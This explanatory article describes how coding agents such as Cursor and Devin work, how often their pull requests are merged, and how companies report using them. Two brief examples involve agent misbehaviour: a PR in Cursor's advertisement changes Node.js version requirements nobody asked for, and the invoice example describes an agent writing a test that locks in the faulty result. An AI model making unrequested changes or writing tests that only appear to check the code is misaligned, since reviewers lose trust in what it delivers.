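# Coding agents in production: what has worked, and why long runs fail

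## What is a coding agent, and what do Cursor and Devin sell?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the files, changes some of them, runs the project's tests and returns a proposed change for review. Cursor and Devin are two of the best-known coding agents. Cursor is made by Anysphere, a San Francisco startup that SpaceX bought in August 2026, and Devin by Cognition, also in San Francisco. Their main competitors are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. AI that finishes programming tasks on its own existed mostly as a viral demonstration video in 2024 and had become a business worth billions of dollars a year by the end of 2026.

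### One bug fix, step by step

In a small, invented example, a company's billing software sets each invoice's due date one month after the issue date. An invoice issued on 31 January gets a due date of 3 March, because February has no 31st day and the code carries the extra days into March. A developer types an instruction to make invoices issued on the 31st fall due on the last day of the next month, and to propose the change.

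The instruction goes first to the harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, manages what the model reads, and handles errors. The harness adds its own standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends all the text to the model. The model (for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Model companies bill by the token.

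A model cannot open a file by itself, but it can output a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, in this case search the codebase for "due_date". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text so far and sends everything back to the model. Three files contain the phrase. The model then outputs a tool call to read the most likely one, and the harness adds that file's contents to the text too. This cycle of model output, tool call and result is the agent loop, and it continues until the agent stops or someone stops it.

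The model then outputs new versions of four lines, which cap the due date at the last day of the following month, and the harness writes them into the file. Another tool call runs the tests, small programs that compare the code's behavior with known right answers. Forty-one pass and one fails, because for a December invoice the new code looks up the length of month 13. The error message goes into the text like any other result. On the next turn the model outputs a second edit, which rolls December over into January of the following year, and this time every test passes.

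The first edit looked plausible, and the agent would have handed it over if no test had covered December. For the same reason, a careful agent starts by reproducing the bug, for example with a new test for 31 January that fails before the edit and passes after it. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes Devin working in this order on a real bug in the logarithm calculations of sympy, a Python algebra library. Devin set up the code environment, reproduced the bug, then wrote the fix and tested it.

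By now the text holds the instruction, the search results, a whole file, two edits and an error message. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness has to send all of this again every turn. It must fit in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Fixing an invoice bug uses only a small part of the window, but a run of many hours leaves little room.

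The last tool call opens a pull request (PR), a proposed code change that goes to review before it joins the main codebase. Continuous integration (CI) then builds and tests the change automatically, usually on a clean machine, where a fix that depended on a quirk of the first computer will fail. If CI passes, a reviewer reads the change and either merges it into the codebase or sends it back. Everything from the instruction to the stop is one run, which Cognition calls a session.

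Code that passes its tests still needs careful review. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, shows a mock Slack conversation in which a developer wants links that lead straight to individual entries in a list of product changes. A colleague tags the agent, and a PR comes back within minutes. The PR adds the links, but it also changes the version requirements for Node.js, the software that runs the code, across the whole project, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned them. Because this is an advertisement, the extra change is presumably meant to look helpful, but a reviewer would still have to work out whether it was safe.

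### Completion, watched agents and cloud agents

The oldest way to use a language model for code is completion in an editor, which has no loop. The developer types, the model proposes the next few lines, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. GitHub Copilot began this way, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026), and Cursor describes its own beginnings similarly. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, since a person looks at each one before it enters the file.

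An agent that the developer watches runs the loop in the editor or in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The developer sees each search and edit and can interrupt. In the invoice case, someone who knew that the billing rules were in a different file could say so after the first search and save the rest of the run. Claude Code started as a terminal agent of this kind. Codex has a terminal version, Copilot has since added an agent mode, and Cursor sells watched agents in its desktop editor and for the terminal.

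A cloud agent works unattended on its own remote machine. The developer hands over a task, closes the laptop and comes back to a pull request. Cognition distinguishes cloud agents, which do the job while the developer is away, from local agents, which make the developer faster. One person can start several cloud agents at once. But nobody is watching when a run goes wrong at an early step, so later steps may build on the mistake, and the reviewer sees it only at the end, in a change that looks finished.

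Devin began as a cloud agent and Cursor as an editor, but their products now overlap almost completely. Cursor offers cloud agents that build and test software on their own computers, automations, a tool that reviews PRs on GitHub, and Grok Bot, which signs in to a customer's other software and returns finished work. Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* lists cloud, desktop and terminal versions of Devin. The cloud version starts Windows, Mac or Linux machines as needed, tests what it has built in a browser and can record a video of the test. Teams can call it from Slack or set it to respond when CI fails. Codex, Claude Code and Copilot also have cloud versions. A statistic about "Cursor users" or "Copilot users" may therefore include both people who accept completions all day and people who hand over whole tasks, and it means little unless the reader knows the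 proportion of each.

The model inside the product also changes. The demonstrations on Cursor's home page run on models from SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and OpenAI. Devin combines several companies' models with Cognition's own. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) presented Cognition's newest model on 24 November. It is a version of the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 that Cognition trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It scored 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own test of whether code is good enough to merge, up from 24.1 for the previous version. A success rate measured on Devin in the spring may therefore describe a version that is no longer sold.

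### Two companies, two routes

Cognition began in January 2024 and showed Devin to the public on 12 March of that year, calling it the first AI software engineer. Wu, Cognition's chief executive, reported results on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues without help, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system, but it still failed on about six in seven. The launch video went viral, and would-be customers had to join a waiting list.

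On 14 July 2025, Cognition signed an agreement to buy Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised the seller. Windsurf's chief executive and several co-founders had just left for Google in a separate $2.4 billion deal, as VentureBeat reported, so Cognition got the product, the brand and the remaining staff. Neither company disclosed what Cognition paid. Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350 corporate customers, according to Cognition figures reported by Verdict. Cognition then began to combine the two products, adding Devin to Windsurf in April 2026 and releasing Devin Desktop in June.

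Anysphere was founded in 2022 and launched Cursor in 2023. By the end of 2025, investors valued the company at almost $30 billion, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced in April that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion and would otherwise pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. It chose to buy Cursor, and WTOP (2026) reported the regulatory filing in June. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor kept its name and says the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, which could lead to stronger models that cost less to run.

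Both companies resell models from firms whose own coding agents compete with theirs. Anthropic, for example, supplies Opus to Cursor and Devin and also sells Claude Code. Anysphere responded by joining a company that makes models. Cognition has stayed independent and uses that as a selling point. Its *Do it all with Devin* (2026) says that the company can choose and combine the models best suited to the work, including its own, and does not tie customers to one provider. Wu told Shao that the product around the model matters more as models improve, because engineers need more ways to direct and inspect the work, though he has an obvious interest in that being true. Shao also raised the opposite possibility, that better versions of Codex and Claude Code could leave customers with less reason to pay for Devin.

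So far customers are paying. Cognition reports its revenue as an annualized run rate, which scales recent income, typically a month's, up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this is well above what it actually earned over the past twelve months. The rate was $492 million in May 2026 and almost $900 million on 8 September, when investors put in more than $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion. On 25 September, Cognition (2026) announced that the rate had passed $1 billion. On 3 December, Cognition (2026) gave a rate of over $1.4 billion and a new valuation of $78 billion.

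Cursor's revenue is less certain. The market research firm IDC, in *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), put it near $2.6 billion a year in June. ABI Research, another market research firm also writing before the purchase closed, put it at $4 billion. Both firms were repeating reported figures, and these differ so much that either one is best treated as a rough indication.

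Revenue on this scale shows demand but doesn't measure reliability. Customers who pay by usage are charged for runs that end in rejected PRs as well as for successful ones, and a company may buy access for thousands of engineers long before it knows how much of the output it will keep. The December announcement reported that the number of Devin PRs merged each day had risen 95% since the September funding round, which is closer to a measure of reliability. But Cognition published neither the starting number nor the number of PRs that customers rejected, so the merge rate, the share of PRs accepted into the codebase, could have risen or fallen over those months.

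A month after Cognition passed $1 billion, its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) described agentic software engineering as "far from solved". It said that people have to step in because models have trouble working out what a user intends, keeping to unwritten constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. The best FrontierCode 2.0 score in the results Cognition published in November was 47.3, from Claude Opus 5.5.

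In the autumn of 2026 the vendors turned to agents that keep running after a task is done. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet are general-purpose assistants that connect to Codex and Claude Code. Cognition's Devin Bots, launched on 17 November, are built specifically to look after software for days or weeks by managing other Devin agents. In *Devin Bot に毎朝のパフォーマンス改善を任せてみた*, 芳賀 (2026), an engineer at the Japanese company kickflow, describes setting one up just by answering its questions in a chat and getting a first pull request about 25 minutes later. The Bot now goes through the production data at six every morning and proposes ways to make the product faster.

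## How often is the agents' code accepted?

Maintainers of public software projects merge roughly 40% to 90% of the pull requests (PRs) that coding agents open, depending on the agent and on how researchers count. They usually merge a larger share of the PRs that people open in the same projects, about 85% to 91%. Almost all of this evidence comes from GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects and lets anyone look up what happened to a PR in them. Companies' private codebases, where much of the paid work happens, have no such public record.

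### Public projects up to the end of 2025

Most studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of agents' PRs. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for traces that agents leave, such as Devin's bot account, branch names starting with "codex/" and the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). By 22 June 2025 they had 456,535 PRs from five agents. Codex had opened 411,621 of these, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks earlier. The dataset does not include PRs where a developer deleted the trace or copied an agent's code into a change of their own. In popular repositories, maintainers accepted the agents' PRs less often than people's.

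AIDev has since grown to 932,791 PRs, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Later studies mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars each (stars are GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). These PRs date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of them. Codex raises that average considerably because it opened 65% of the PRs and had a merge rate of 82.6%, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined.

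The closest comparison with human work covers only Claude Code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 PRs containing the words "Generated with Claude Code" from 157 repositories, all opened between late February and the end of April 2025. It compares them with 567 PRs that the same developers wrote for the same repositories without the agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code PRs and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged Claude Code PRs, 54.9% were accepted exactly as first submitted, compared with 58.5% of the merged human PRs, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, maintainers merged 46% of the Claude Code PRs without changes.

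"Untouched" here means that the PR contained a single commit, or saved set of changes. A PR also counts as untouched if the developer corrected the agent's code before that commit, so the true share may be lower. When developers revised a PR after submitting it, they fixed a bug in 47.7% of cases and updated documentation in 29.0%. Claude was listed as a coauthor of the revisions in 41% of these PRs, so the agent often did part of the revision work.

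Ehsani and colleagues report a rate of 59.0% for Claude Code in an overlapping period, 25 percentage points lower than Watanabe and colleagues do. That gap is larger than most of the differences between agents in Ehsani's data. Ehsani's 459 PRs included some that were still open, which Watanabe's group left out. Watanabe's group also included repositories with as few as 10 stars, and it dropped 176 PRs because it could not find enough human PRs by the same developer. That probably removed many newcomers, whose work maintainers have less reason to trust.

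*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) takes some of this into account. The study followed 489 Python repositories until 20 November 2025 and counted only closed PRs. Maintainers had merged 7,293 of the 9,428 agent PRs, or 77%, compared with a steady 84% to 86% of human PRs. The study also estimated each agent's merge rate in a typical repository, using a statistical model that allows for some projects being stricter than others.

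| Agent | All PRs to July 2025, Ehsani and colleagues | Closed PRs in Python projects to November 2025, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | The same Python projects, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% of 21,799 | 90.0% of 6,057 | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% of 1,541 | 53.8% of 541 | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% of 459 | 75.8% of 219 | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% of 4,827 | 37.8% of 1,355 | 43.0% |
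| Copilot | 43.0% of 4,970 | 69.4% of 1,259 | 59.6% |

The adjustment lowers Codex's acceptance rate by more than 16 percentage points, which suggests that many of its PRs went to projects that accept most of the PRs they receive. Claude Code then has the highest rate, but its sample is small and its lead over Codex could be due to chance. Devin has the lowest rate in the Python projects with or without the adjustment. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues note that the repositories where Devin is used tend to have fewer stars and may have different standards for contributions. They found no clear evidence that agents' PRs were accepted more often the longer a project had been using agents.

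### When a product opens the PR

Copilot's 43.0% is partly a result of how Ehsani's group counted PRs. They counted PRs still waiting for a decision as not merged, and many of Copilot's were probably still waiting, because its agent first appears in the data on 19 May 2025, about two months before the collection ended. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives Copilot 68.0% on a subset of the same data, limited to closed PRs that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

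Copilot also opens its PRs early. A maintainer assigns it an issue, which is a written bug report or request, and the agent does the work and opens the PR. Anyone who dislikes the result then has to reject a PR. In the cloud version of Codex, the user can review the changes before deciding whether to open a PR, so a bad run often ends without one. People who use Claude Code in a terminal can likewise discard a failed attempt before anything reaches GitHub. Codex would therefore probably have a higher merge rate than Copilot even if both wrote equally good code.

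### Devin in 2026

All of these figures describe agents from 2025. Amplifying, a website that tracks and ranks coding agents, has newer numbers for Devin. It counts only the PRs that Devin visibly opens in public GitHub projects, which can be of any size. Each count covers eight weeks and ends about ten days before the page's latest update, so that recent PRs have had time to be merged.

Amplifying's *Devin* reports that users merged 38,374 of 63,599 Devin PRs (60.3%) from 22 June to 16 August 2026. The autumn version of the page reports that they merged 58,822 of 83,590 (70.4%) from 24 August to 18 October. Cognition's own figure for Devin is 67%, which falls between the two.

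Devin may have improved between the two counts, since Cognition released a new model for it on 10 September. But its users also changed. In August, 1,756 people had opened the most recent 12,596 PRs that Amplifying sampled, while in the autumn only 1,220 people had opened about the same number. When fewer people open more PRs each, a few heavy users who merge nearly everything can raise the average even if the code hasn't changed.

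GitHub recorded a formal review for only 4.9% of the merged PRs in the summer count and 13.1% in the autumn count, and some of those reviews came from bots. In a sample of 120 merged PRs, half were merged within 23 minutes. Many of these PRs presumably come from hobby projects in which one person gives Devin a task and then merges the result. GitHub doesn't record a review when someone just reads a change and merges it, so that person may have read the code carefully or not at all.

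Projects with more at stake have more of their PRs reviewed by people. In Amplifying's autumn sample, a person other than the author had reviewed 51.6% of the merged PRs in repositories that belong to a company or have at least 10 stars, compared with 18.3% across all the repositories sampled. The more detailed figures are unreliable, though. The median time to merge for PRs with a human review fell from 13.4 hours in one sample to 1.8 hours in the next, even though the two samples overlap by about two weeks.

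Public PRs are a poor substitute for private ones when measuring how often agents' code is accepted. A company may be stricter than a hobbyist, because it often requires a second engineer to approve each change. It may also get better code from agents, because its engineers know the codebase and can write more precise instructions. Stricter review would lower the acceptance rate and better code would raise it, and we can't tell from public data which effect is larger.

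### Why maintainers reject PRs

A rejected PR doesn't always contain bad code. Ehsani and colleagues took 600 rejected PRs, spread across the five agents, and sorted them by the main reason for rejection. The largest group, 228 PRs (38%), had closed without a meaningful response from a person. Another 142 (23%) duplicated the work of another PR, and 99 (17%) failed the project's automatic builds or tests. Only 34 were classified as having incorrect or incomplete code, and 24 added something the maintainers didn't want. The researchers could no longer open 38 of the PRs.

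Abandonment, though, is weak evidence of what was wrong with the code, if anything. A maintainer may have seen that a change was poor and moved on without commenting. Watanabe and colleagues had the same difficulty, because 59 of their 92 rejected Claude Code PRs had closed without an explanation. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started from 11,048 closed PRs in repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 61% of these PRs. The study had to discard 1,249 of them because no human had commented.

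The code looks worse in rejected PRs that have review comments. Functional failures are the most common problem in these PRs, according to a study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes. Ehsani's count of 34 faulty implementations is therefore probably too low, because some of the abandoned PRs and at least some of those that failed their tests must have been faulty too.

Some duplicates, however, may be a normal part of using agents. A developer can start several agents on the same task, merge the best result and close the rest, which lowers the merge rate even though the developer got what they wanted. Watanabe and colleagues also found five PRs that developers had opened only to trigger automatic checks, not to merge, and others that went unmerged because the team had solved the problem another way.

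Size and test results matter more consistently. In Ehsani's data, unmerged PRs tended to change more lines and files, and each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. Merge rates also vary by type of task, with documentation near the top and performance improvements at the bottom. One maintainer closed a PR, complaining that it was "a LOT to review", and asked for smaller ones. Agents make that problem worse by writing more. The Claude Code PRs in Watanabe's sample added a median of 48 lines and came with a 355-word description, compared with 24 lines and 56 words for the human PRs.

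### Passing the tests and being mergeable

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, on which Cognition tested the first Devin, run tests on the agent's code and count the share of tasks that pass, without human review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked whether maintainers would agree with the tests. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked for unfair tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

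Because maintainers often disagree, METR mixed in 47 human PRs that these projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this correction, the agents' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the PRs than when tests did, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the PRs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected PRs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke existing code, or didn't solve the original problem even though they passed the tests.

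METR doesn't present this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a PR after the first review. The reviewers had no CI results. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. METR also asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. Maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this widening gap is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the difference in growth shrinks and loses its statistical significance when only the best models of each period count.

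Cognition wrote its FrontierCode benchmark to measure directly whether maintainers would merge an agent's code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects worked with Cognition on the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in the older benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to work out some of what the maintainer wants. Each task has a checklist that covers correctness, test quality, style and the scope of the change. Some of the checks are for blockers, which are faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code.

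A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of everything on the list. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are not merge rates, because a solution can pass every blocker and still lose points for details that a maintainer would accept. Cognition separately reports a pass rate, which is the share of solutions that pass every blocker. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in version 1.1 also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution on the internet.

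Cognition made version 2.0 harder in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and its tasks include 43% more blockers. One emphasis is thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instruction mentions only one place. In the invoice example, a thorough agent would check whether the software also calculates payment reminder dates by the same faulty rule. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. The open-weight Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%.

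FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the PR that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in the original PRs. Some merged human PRs would lose points on FrontierCode or even fail. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the merged human PRs they reviewed. A score of 45% may therefore understate how much of the code a busy maintainer would accept.

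Cognition also sells an agent and trains models that appear in the ranking. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the hardest 100 tasks of version 1.1, just behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 50.9%, and advertises it as 64% cheaper. On Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition did not write, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although SWE-2 was slightly ahead on an older version of that benchmark. A company that knows its own benchmark in detail can end up training for it, even unintentionally.

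To its credit, Cognition then published version 2.0 of the benchmark, on which its own SWE-2 scored only about 24%, far behind Opus 5.5. SWE-2.1 later scored 41.3%, but that result is harder to trust than the earlier low one because Cognition had a strong incentive to raise the score and knew exactly what the benchmark rewards.

### Code that stays in the codebase

Developers who use Cursor work alongside the agent in the editor, so much of their code never becomes a separate agent PR. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes the measure Cursor uses instead, the keep rate, which is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. If the developer has rewritten half of the code by then, the agent's first answer was probably poor. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. A request for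 the next feature suggests that the code worked, and a pasted error message suggests that it didn't.

The keep rate reflects repairs that developers make before or after a merge, which a merge rate misses. But it also counts bad code as kept if nobody notices the problem, and good code as lost if the team drops the feature. Cursor uses the keep rate to compare versions of its harness by giving them to different users. These errors matter less in that comparison because they affect both versions in much the same way. Heule and Katz publish no keep rates, so customers can't use the measure to compare Cursor with Devin or any other agent.

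## Which kinds of work have companies handed over with success?

Companies report their best results with coding agents on repetitive work that is easy to check, such as moving old code to a new platform or fixing flaws that a security scanner has found. Agents do worse when they have to work out what the user wants. Most of the evidence about companies comes from Cognition, which chooses the customers it writes about. Public pull requests provide more independent but rougher evidence.

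### Task types in public projects

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* sorts 7,156 closed PRs, all with outside reviews or comments, by type of task. Maintainers merged 84.0% of chores (routine maintenance) and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) uses the same dataset without requiring outside feedback and includes 33,549 PRs, some of them still open. Because the two studies overlap, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

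| Type of task | All agents, filtered sample | Codex, all PRs | Cursor, all PRs | Claude Code, all PRs | Devin, all PRs | Copilot, all PRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | 84.0% | 84% | 74% | 71% | 57% | 44% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| Restructuring code | 71.2% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 57% | 48% |
| New features | 66.1% | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
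| Tests | 61.5% | 84% | 62% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 68% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 27% |

The first column of figures comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* and the others from Rahman and colleagues. Claude Code opened only six of the test PRs and three of the performance PRs, so its rates for those two kinds of work mean very little.

Documentation does well in both samples, perhaps because agents write it well, or because maintainers read it less strictly than code. Test PRs give reason to be cautious about high merge rates. Maintainers merged 84% of Codex's 2,029 test PRs, but only 59.6% of those in the filtered sample, where there was evidence that someone else had looked at the change. In the larger sample, 90.6% of all PRs had no review comments. People may merge tests without much scrutiny and find fault once they look, or they may comment mostly when something is already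 wrong.

The choice of agent can matter as much as the type of task, which *Comparing AI Coding Agents* describes as a dominant factor. On bug fixes, maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's PRs, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. The gap between Codex and Devin is wider than the gap in merge rates between chores and performance work. No agent came first in every category. Claude Code had the highest rate on documentation, 92.3%, but from only 13 PRs, of which 12 were merged. Of 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same type of task, only six showed a difference that was clearly not due to chance, and five of those were on bug fixes.

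### Cognition's own review of Devin

Devin's merge rate in the filtered sample rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, with large swings from week to week. It rose even though new features, which maintainers accept less often, made up a growing share of Devin's work.

Cognition reported a similar improvement in a 2025 "performance review" of Devin, about eighteen months after the launch. Users had merged 67% of its PRs, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition didn't say which PRs it had counted or whether customers had started giving Devin easier tasks. In an early outside trial, Answer.AI, a small research company, gave Devin 20 tasks and counted three successes. Twenty tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and that version of Devin has long since been replaced.

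Cognition credits part of the improvement to Devin's better understanding of large codebases. The underlying models have also changed. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, said that many AI coding tools were useful only for narrow tasks until late 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*).

According to the review, Devin was best at tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, with clear requirements at the start and a verifiable result. At one large bank, it migrated each file of a data-processing system in three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 for an engineer. Another customer reported that Devin took 1.5 minutes per security flaw instead of 30. Cognition didn't say whether these times include the engineers' review, which could easily take longer than 1.5 minutes.

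The weaknesses Cognition reported are more informative, since it had no commercial reason to invent them. Devin couldn't take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgment. For visual design, it needed details such as color codes and spacing values. It usually did worse when the user kept adding instructions after it had started, whereas a junior engineer can learn from corrections along the way. Newer models have probably reduced these problems but not solved them.

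### Migrations at Nubank, Mercedes-Benz and Itaú

Nubank, a digital bank, wanted to split the system that prepared its business data, which had more than 6 million lines of code, into smaller parts. The bank expected that moving the roughly 100,000 pieces of code would occupy more than 1,000 engineers over 18 months. The pieces varied too much for a simple script to handle but were similar enough to make the work tedious.

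Cognition's *How Nubank refactors millions of lines of code to improve engineering efficiency* describes how the bank collected examples that its engineers had already migrated by hand. Some were used to train Devin further, and the rest to test it. The training doubled Devin's completion score on that test and cut the time per piece of the migration from about 40 minutes to 10. Devin also wrote small scripts for recurring steps, such as identifying which country a file belonged to from its location. Engineers reviewed each change, adjusted it if necessary and merged it.

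Cognition reports that using Devin for this work took 8 to 12 times fewer engineering hours and cost over 20 times less. The first figure compares the hours an engineer typically needs for a piece of the work with the hours people spent instructing Devin and reviewing its output. The second compares the cost of running Devin with an engineer's pay. It can't include the time people still spent, because if engineers still work a twelfth of the original hours, their pay alone is a twelfth of the original cost, which limits the total saving to 12-fold even if Devin is free.

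Cognition doesn't say how many pieces Devin migrated or how many errors appeared later. Still, an eightfold reduction in hours would be large, and the baseline is better than most because Nubank's engineers had done the same task themselves.

The best-known figure has a weaker baseline. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz cut an eight-month modernization project to eight days. According to New Market Pitch's *How's Cognition doing these days?*, the eight months was an estimate, and Devin analyzed more than 200,000 lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, during a four-week pilot. It is unclear whether the eight days included testing the new code and putting it into use, or what happened in the rest of the four weeks.

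Two other COBOL projects took much longer. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) describes a large, unnamed carmaker that used Devin to migrate a customs workflow of only 25,000 lines. The migration took months, and Cognition estimates that Devin cut the cost by 73%. Mercedes-Benz had earlier used a different AI tool to convert 1.3 million lines of its pricing software to Java in "just a few months", according to ZenML's *Mainframe to Cloud Migration with AI-Powered Code Transformation* (2025). These projects may have been harder than the pilot, but their length is a reason not to plan a whole migration around the eight-day figure.

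Itaú Unibanco, Brazil's largest bank, had a fixed deadline because the government was adding letters to numeric corporate tax IDs. Itaú's COBOL programs stored these IDs under many different names, so the bank's experts first traced the data with specialized tools and found about 20 variations. They then wrote a playbook of reusable instructions, with rules such as COBOL's limit of 72 characters per line. Other agents the bank had tried broke these rules and produced code that failed on the mainframe.

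With the playbook, Devin made the changes across hundreds of programs. Cognition reports that the work was finished three months early and caused no errors in production. These results are self-reported, but a government deadline and a count of production errors are firmer measures than an estimate of time saved. The comparison with the other agents is less fair, because Cognition doesn't mention whether they had the same playbook. Devin also didn't do the job alone, since the bank's experts did the difficult work of finding the variations.

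### Security fixes and tests

Itaú also uses Devin to fix security flaws. When a scanner finds suspicious code, Devin analyzes it and writes a fix, and an engineer reviews the result. Cognition's *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale* reports that Devin resolves about 70% of these flaws "automatically", although an engineer still reviews the fixes. The figure covers only flaws that a scanner can find, many of them simple. Cognition doesn't break it down by severity, and doesn't report how many fixes the engineers rejected or what share of the flaws the bank fixed before it used Devin.

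Itaú began with a better test, comparing teams that used Devin with teams that didn't, but gave it up because people kept finding new uses for Devin. The bank then had one squad adopt Devin for most of its work. The squad delivered two releases in three months, twice as many as planned. The plan is a poor baseline because it may have been cautious, and a squad chosen for such a trial may be unusually keen. Cognition also reports that throughput rose 20–30% across the bank, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

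Writing tests is another common use. RV Tech, a joint venture of the carmakers Rivian and Volkswagen, has Devin write tests that run vehicle software in a simulation. Cognition's *How Rivian and VW's Joint Venture Uses AI to Ship the Future* advertises a 10- to 15-fold increase in speed. The figure comes from a manager's estimate that the team could reach 10 to 15 tests a day, compared with the one or two an engineer might write by hand.

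Devin usually writes almost all of the test code at RV Tech, and the engineers concentrate on whether each test checks the right thing. They need to, because a test can pass and still be useless. In the invoice example, an agent might write a test that expects an invoice issued on 31 January to fall due on 3 March, because that is what the faulty code produces. This test would raise test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. The value of Itaú's increase in coverage from about 50% to over 90% therefore depends on how well the engineers reviewed the new tests.

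### Citigroup and the customers who don't appear in case studies

Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors on an earnings call on 13 October 2026 that 14,000 engineers used Devin, as Shao reports. Fraser also said that the bank had moved work in-house as a result and spent 30% less on technology vendors than a year earlier. A chief executive has to be more careful on an earnings call than in an advertisement. But the number of users measures only adoption, and the 30% is not a net saving, because the bank also has to pay for Devin and for the employees who now do the work.

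Cognition's *Modernizing financial services with autonomous AI engineers* advertises a rollout to 40,000 developers at Citi, almost three times as many as Fraser reported using it. Cognition's Scott Wu projected that the bank could save about $1.5 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* notes that Citi has not reported such a saving, and that the bank's total annual spending on technology advances is about $2 billion. Wu also said that customers' analyses showed returns on Devin of 6 to 15 times their spending, but nobody has audited those figures.

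Vendors rarely publish case studies about disappointed customers, so the case studies can't show how often deployments fail. A McKinsey survey of 334 product and engineering leaders in the second quarter of 2026 gives some idea. Dina reports that AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter of organizations, but that productivity fell at 30% of organizations. The survey covered AI in general rather than Devin, and McKinsey has a reason to stress the gap between organizations, because it now sells help with adopting Devin. Even so, the survey is a reason to doubt that every company will get Nubank's results.

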